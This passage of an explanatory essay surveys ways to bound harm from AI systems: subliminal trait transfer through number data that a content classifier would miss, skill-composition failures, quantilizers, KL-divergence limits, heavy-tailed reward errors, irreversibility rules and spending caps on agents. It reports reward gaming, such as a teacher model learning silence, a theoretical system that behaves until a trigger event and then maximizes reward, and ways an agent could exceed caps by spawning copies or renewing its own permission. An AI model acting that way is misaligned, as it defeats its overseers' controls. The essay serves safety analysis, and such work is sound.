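Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment for several animals, using datasets of 10,000 number sequences each. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before this training, and in up to 50.4 percent after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The figure reached 97.9 percent when the researchers told the Qwen model, in both training and testing, that it was ChatGPT.

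They also found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, and was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. It disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. When the model's standing instructions named it as Qwen in training but were blank in the test, the wolf figure never rose above 13.1 percent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behavior.

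These conditions make the effect a poor tool for an attacker, but researchers found them only through experiments after the effect was known. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish the details of that service, so the explanation for open models may not apply to these two. A classifier that searched this training data for any mention of an animal would have passed all of it.

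### Evidence that models combine skills badly

The number of possible combinations matters only if models can combine what they know. Zhao and colleagues cite an early test of this ability by Dziri and colleagues, which used whole-number multiplication and a problem solved by combining solutions to smaller problems. Language models did well on small cases and much worse as the cases grew. One reason is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *q*^*n*.

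*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported a similar collapse in models trained to reason at length. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of disks.

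*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the puzzle mostly tests whether a model can write out a long list of moves without a mistake. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.99 percent of the time has less than a 4 percent chance of getting them all right. When asked instead for a short program that prints the fifteen-disk solution, the models tested nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. This test was preliminary, but it is more relevant to an agent that can run code.

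The Apple researchers answered that random slips were not the main cause. They set DeepSeek-R1 to choose the most probable token every time, which removes the randomness, and it still failed at eight disks. However, a model that always picks the most probable token can still be wrong at any step, so this test does not rule out accumulated errors. Models also failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves, so length does not explain every failure.

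Later studies locate the weakness more precisely. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a small model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model's success rate rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 percent on combinations it had not seen, such as a rotating box that also moves, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on basic skills helped little with tasks that also required a skill the model had not practiced.

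Some results from 2026 go beyond recombining familiar exercises. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported. In December, according to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. No training set could have contained these results, since nobody had found them. The models may well have built them from known methods, but the argument from generalization requires only that old material can support new behavior. Mathematics gives a model unusual help because a computer can check each attempted proof, so success there is weaker evidence about tasks in which mistakes are hard to detect.

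### Whether failure could serve as a limit

A model's weakness could limit the harm it can cause if the weakness were permanent and every way of causing the harm required the missing skill. The weakness reported by Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* does not meet the second condition. They trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers and new forms of solution, but remained weak at one form in which the steps nest inside each other on one side. An ordinary program can search through all the forms, and there is no reason to think harmful tasks require that one.

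Other weaknesses change with a model's settings. In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, DeepSeek-R1 failed at four or more blocks when it always chose the most probable token. When the Apple researchers allowed some randomness, it did not fail completely until there were 30. An operator who had taken four blocks as the model's limit would have badly underestimated it.

Different models also fail on different tasks. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks in which a model has to simulate an environment in text. For 61 percent of the tasks, at least one model succeeded, and 14 of the models each solved at least one task that no other model solved. Someone who can choose among models is therefore limited only by the tasks that all of them fail.

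Accumulated errors offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, like the simulated one that AISI used, and that an agent completes each step 90 percent of the time. Its chance of completing all of them at the first try is

0.9³² ≈ 3 percent.

If the agent can tell when a step has failed, and a failure does no lasting damage, it can simply try again. With up to three independent tries, each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, and the whole attack succeeds with a probability of

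0.999³² ≈ 97 percent.

Defenders can make this harder by locking an account after one wrong password, for example, but the protection then comes from the lock.

Failure can also be harmful in itself. If an agent that pays invoices gets one account number in a hundred wrong, it sends one payment in a hundred to a stranger, and its unreliability does not limit the size of that payment.

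## Limits that can be enforced without predicting the model

Nobody knows the most that a token or training example can contribute to harm, but an operator can restrict what a system does without that figure. Some designs limit how far the system's choices may depart from those of a trusted person, which limits how likely a harmful act is. Others limit the amount of money or the number of machines or people the system can affect, which limits the size of the harm.

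### Quantilizers

A system that always chooses the action with the highest score is dangerous if the score leaves out something important. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, describes a system whose task is to make money on the stock market. The system would cause a market crash if doing so scored highest.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a safer design called a quantilizer in a 2016 paper. It starts from a trusted distribution, such as the probability that a human trader would choose each possible action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random, in proportion to its original probability. With *q* at 0.01, it picks from the top 1 percent of what the trader might do.

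If the trader chooses action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer chooses it with probability

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*,

as Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, explains. Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm from each action, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up all the actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the trader)/*q*.

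Suppose that the trader would cause a crash with one decision in a million. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with a probability of at most

10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

The trusted distribution works somewhat like an inventory, because it contains a fixed probability of harm that the quantilizer can multiply by at most 100. The probability of a crash increases by the full factor of 100 only if every action that causes a crash ranks in the top 1 percent. The designer does not have to know which actions cause crashes.

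This limits the probability of a crash but not its size, so the quantilizer and the trader have the same worst case.

The factor of 100 also applies only to a single choice. Suppose that a crash requires three particular actions in a row, and the trader takes each one independently with a probability of 1 in 100. The trader's probability of causing a crash is then 10⁻⁶. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately could take all three actions with certainty, which would multiply the risk by a million. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A designer can avoid the problem by applying the quantilizer once, to whole plans, but the system then has to rank complete plans before it starts.

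Someone also has to know the trader's own rate of harm. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most one in a million, an observer would have to watch about three million independent decisions without a crash. Carey adds that a real quantilizer works from a sample of demonstrations, so it only approximates the ideal one.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each task, the score differed from what the designer wanted. In pinball, for example, a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than systems that maximized the score. But only one quantilizer, with *q* at 0.01 on the hopping task, clearly did better than a system that just imitated people. The quantilizers did somewhat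 worse than imitation on driving and pinball, and pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

### Limits on KL divergence

Developers more often keep a model close to trusted behavior by applying a penalty during reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. The predictions contain errors that the first model could exploit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that developers commonly reduce this risk by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior.

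The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces outcome *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) and the new one with probability *P*(*x*), the divergence is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = the sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the original model answers yes half the time and the new one always answers yes, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

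Suppose that a harmful act has a baseline probability of ε and that the divergence is at most *k* nats. To find the greatest possible new probability *p*, sort all the outcomes into harmful and harmless. Grouping outcomes never increases the divergence, so

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)) ≤ *k*.

Splitting the logarithms gives

*p* ln(1/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln(1/(1 − ε)) + [*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)] ≤ *k*.

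The second term is never negative, and the bracket is never below −ln 2, its value when *p* is one half. Therefore

*p* ≤ (*k* + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

For a one-in-a-million act and a limit of 5 nats, this is

(5 + 0.69)/13.8 ≈ 0.41.

If the original model would take a harmful act once in a million times, the new model could take it two times in five. The derivation behind this figure is not loose, because a model that takes the harmful act 41 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original, has a divergence of just under 5 nats.

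The next table compares the limit with that of a quantilizer.

| Baseline probability of harm | Most a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 allows | Most a 5-nat KL limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.82 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.41 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.27 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.21 |

Making the act a million times rarer in the original model only halves the KL limit. Yet the quantilizer in the table has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so it would satisfy the 5-nat limit. The difference is that a quantilizer restricts the increase for every action separately, while KL divergence is an average, and a model can spend all of it on one act. To hold a one-in-a-million act to 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to set the KL limit at about 0.00036 nats, which leaves the model almost no room to improve. (That figure comes from the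 full inequality, because the simplified formula is too loose for very small *k*.)

### When the baseline is an imitation

These calculations assume that the baseline can be trusted, but in practice it is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system can stay close to this imitation model and still act nothing like the people it imitates. If people never press a certain button, but the imitation model presses it 1 percent of the time because its training data don't rule that out, a system can also press it 1 percent of the time with zero divergence from the imitation model.

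The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what people do, and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that fits the data can be extended with the instruction "if event *E* happens, do whatever earns the most reward from then on". If *E* has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well. If the instruction takes *n* bits to write, the longer version gets at least 2^−*n* as much weight as the shorter one. A system can therefore wait for *E* and then maximize its reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays at or below 0.69*n* nats, however careful the people being imitated were.

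More training data hardly helps. It makes *E* harder to describe, because the simple events have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows extremely slowly. They note that self-driving car companies similarly keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a student and a second system learned to play the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and could diverge from Mixtral by 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. It learned to say nothing, and the student then often gave empty replies, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the teacher's divergence came from the switch to silence, and staying silent afterward added little. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat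 teacher 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time.

Under a limit of 10 nats, a system can be certain to take an action that the baseline model would take once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher stays silent in even one of 22,000 real teaching conversations, so the imitative baseline probably assigned silence too high a probability. A silent teacher is a trivial harm, and they concede that their systems were too weak to test the whole theory. But the experiment does show a system exploiting a simple behavior that its baseline had not ruled out.

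Developers can underestimate the divergence they permit if they count it per token. A limit of 0.05 nats per token allows 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues recommend counting the total.

They do not think a different measure would solve the problem. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 would let a system do something one time in 100 that the trusted person never does. A KL limit rules out such an act, because the divergence would be infinite. But a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so an operator can rely on this protection only for acts that other software blocks outright.

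As a remedy, they propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person would give it. When the plausible models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models is correct, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the real person. They summarize the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The system asks for help less often as it learns, but when they wrote, nobody knew how to build such an imitator at a practical scale. Even with one, the figure of 0.41 would still apply to an act that the trusted person takes once in a million times.

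### Rare errors of enormous size

Kwa and colleagues identify a problem that would remain even if the baseline were perfect. They treat the reward as the sum of an answer's real usefulness and an error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability of larger values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that, with such an error, a system can reach any average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero while being no more useful than the original model.

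For example, suppose the probability of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³. A system that makes errors above 1,000 happen one time in 100 adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Making errors above a million happen one time in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats, so the system needs less divergence for the same gain when the errors are larger and rarer.

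The same mathematics applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If harm is heavy-tailed and has no maximum, no KL limit above zero can cap the average harm. A quantilizer still multiplies the average by at most 1/*q*, and a cap on payments removes the tail of the financial loss.

Some evidence suggests that heavy-tailed errors are not a serious problem for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, whose scores looked light-tailed overall. They also searched for text with unusually high reward. A system that used the best text they found 1 percent of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by only 0.026. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts and they could not search them all, so this is evidence of a light tail but not proof.

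A developer can also cap the reward, which prevents the problem. But a stock-trading system with a capped reward would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes the system more useful if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness. They think real errors probably are not independent, because earlier experiments found that heavy optimization against small reward models made systems worse.

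### Decision-energy density

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, try to measure a system's power to affect things directly. They define its decision-energy density as

rate of decisions × average impact of a decision × reach,

where reach is the number of processes or places in which each decision takes effect. Suppose that an agent sets refund rules for three online shops. If it makes 1,000 decisions a day, and each costs a shop an average of $50, its decision-energy density is $150,000 a day.

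Decision-energy differs from physical energy because an analyst has to know the impact of the decisions before calculating it. An engineer can measure the energy in a tank first and then calculate the possible harm. The formula for decision-energy also uses the average impact. If an agent makes 999 refunds of $10 and then one of $1 million, the average is about $1,010, but nobody could know that before the last refund. Shu and Wei acknowledge that decision-energy is not conserved, and defend it as a useful concept similar to market power in economics.

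They go on to define a system's control as its decision-energy density multiplied by the fraction of its decisions that take effect without any real chance for others to reverse them. Their theorem states that a human institution will keep more control than any AI system under three conditions:

- AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions.
- AI systems have no direct control of critical resources, such as weapons, power grids and large computing clusters.
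- AI systems can expand their own authority only at a small fixed rate, unless outsiders approve more.

The conditions in Shu and Wei's proof already assume most of its conclusion. They argue that people keep control because the conditions require human approval for irreversible acts, critical resources and expansion. They do not calculate how much control any human institution has. The condition on expansion is also too weak to set a fixed upper limit, because it allows slow growth to continue forever. A system that added 1 percent of its original authority each month would double its authority in a little over eight years.

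The practical proposal that no single AI system should be able to take irreversible actions on its own still stands. An operator can enforce this without predicting what the model will do, for example by requiring a person's signature before a large payment. The operator can also make some actions reversible, for example by moving files the agent deletes to a store that the agent cannot empty.

Someone still has to decide which acts are irreversible, and that list can be incomplete. Sending an email is irreversible if it reveals a secret, so a strict rule would forbid most email. Many reversible acts can also add up to an irreversible one. Unfreezing a business's bank accounts is easy, but if an agent has kept them frozen for a month, the business may have already closed.

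Shu and Wei explain well why such limits tend to weaken. An organization might first let an AI system make recommendations, then carry out low-risk tasks, use more tools, handle exceptions and finally get its own credentials. Each step saves time and looks reasonable. They also warn that people who approve a machine's decisions under time pressure, with little information, may have no real control. They offer no data for this but suggest ways to collect it, such as measuring how often staff override the system.

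### Haddon's strategies applied to an AI agent

The product of rate, impact and reach can become a real upper limit if the operator replaces the average impact with an enforced maximum. Suppose that an online shop runs 20 copies of an agent that issues refunds. The bank lets each copy pay out at most $100 an hour, and each copy's permission to pay expires after 12 hours unless a person renews it. The most the copies can pay out before then is

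20 × $100 × 12 = $24,000.

The limit holds whether the model is mistaken, deceived or trying to steal. A more capable model might reach the limit sooner, but it could exceed it only by finding a flaw in the bank's software, starting more copies or renewing its own permission. If all the copies draw on one account that contains $5,000 and has no overdraft, the limit falls to $5,000, regardless of how many copies there are or how fast they run.

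The table applies each of Haddon's ten strategies to the refund agents.

| Strategy | Example | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not create the hazard | Give the agents no power to pay. | No direct loss from payments |
| 2. Create less of it | Put only $5,000 in the account. | $5,000 |
| 3. Prevent its release | Train the model to reject false claims. | None |
| 4. Change the rate of release | Cap each copy at $100 an hour. | $24,000 in 12 hours |
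| 5. Separate hazard and people | Let each copy see only its own 2,500 customers. | 2,500 customers per copy |
| 6. Add a barrier | Have a clerk approve large refunds. | None, if someone can deceive the clerk |
| 7. Change the hazard | Delay each refund so that the bank can cancel it. | None, unless someone notices in time |
| 8. Strengthen what could be harmed | Keep enough cash to survive a large loss. | None on the loss itself |
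| 9. Counter the damage | Have an alarm freeze the account. | None, if the alarm can fail |
| 10. Repair | Restore altered records from a nightly backup. | One day's changes to the records, but none on leaked data |

Strategies 1 and 2 give the simplest limits because they don't depend on anything happening at the right moment. A speed limit bounds the total only when combined with a time limit. An expiry time is a better way to set that time limit than an alarm, because the payments stop even if nobody notices a problem.

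Separation limits the harm from one faulty copy but may not limit the total harm, because all 20 copies contain the same model. A deceptive message that makes one copy fail may make the rest fail too, and the worst case is then harm to all 50,000 customers. An analyst therefore has to count the copies together, like two buildings that the same fire could reach.

Strategies that don't set a numerical limit on losses are still worth using. Training the model to reject false claims may prevent nearly every loss, and a clerk may catch most of the others. But the shop has to be able to survive the $5,000 or $24,000 loss that is still possible if both fail.

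### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures may do more harm than good. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk would let her climb higher, and the fall would then be worse, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument for AI has the same structure:

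1. An AI system will eventually cause a disaster.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be at the first disaster, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first disaster.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

They present this as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to an implausible conclusion, and invite readers to decide which premise to reject. The argument does not apply to all safety measures, since sterilizing a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

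A similar effect can occur on a small scale. Suppose an untested purchasing agent would waste its $10,000 budget within a month. Thorough testing lets it work for a year without a serious mistake, so the company raises its budget to $1 million. The agent then wastes the larger budget.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, readers objected that the argument assumes its conclusion and overlooks a pause in AI development as a safety measure. The second objection is a good one, because a pause stops AI systems from becoming more powerful and so does not fit the third premise.

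The argument also leaves out every disaster after the first. Cappelen and colleagues consider this objection themselves, with the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They reply that the later disasters may not be certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. That depends on the case, so the reply only weakens the objection.

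Limits on exposure challenge the second premise. A climber who clips her rope to a bolt every two meters can fall about four meters, plus rope stretch, whether she is 10 or 100 meters up. Similarly, a purchasing agent with a fixed $10,000 budget can waste at most $10,000, however capable it becomes. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such measures can be worthwhile, and give the example of handles on the rock face, which help a climber go higher but also let her slow a fall.

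They doubt that such measures would be enough against a very powerful AI, because the people who design and operate the limits make mistakes, and because undoing damage takes more precision than causing it. They add that if damage grows steeply with time, a measure that delays failure or makes its timing less predictable increases the expected damage. That last argument does not apply to a fixed limit, because the possible damage then stops growing. It does apply if a company raises the limit after every year without an incident, the kind of erosion that Shu and Wei describe.

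A related argument is that preventing small accidents removes the warnings that might persuade governments to ban dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to accept a higher risk of serious accidents for the sake of an uncertain ban. Companies could also dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, a very large one might come too late, and there may be no warning at all. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to make use of accidents that happen, not to cause or allow them. Limits on exposure avoid much of this conflict. If an agent empties a $5,000 account, its owner can see the failure and learn from it at a known cost.
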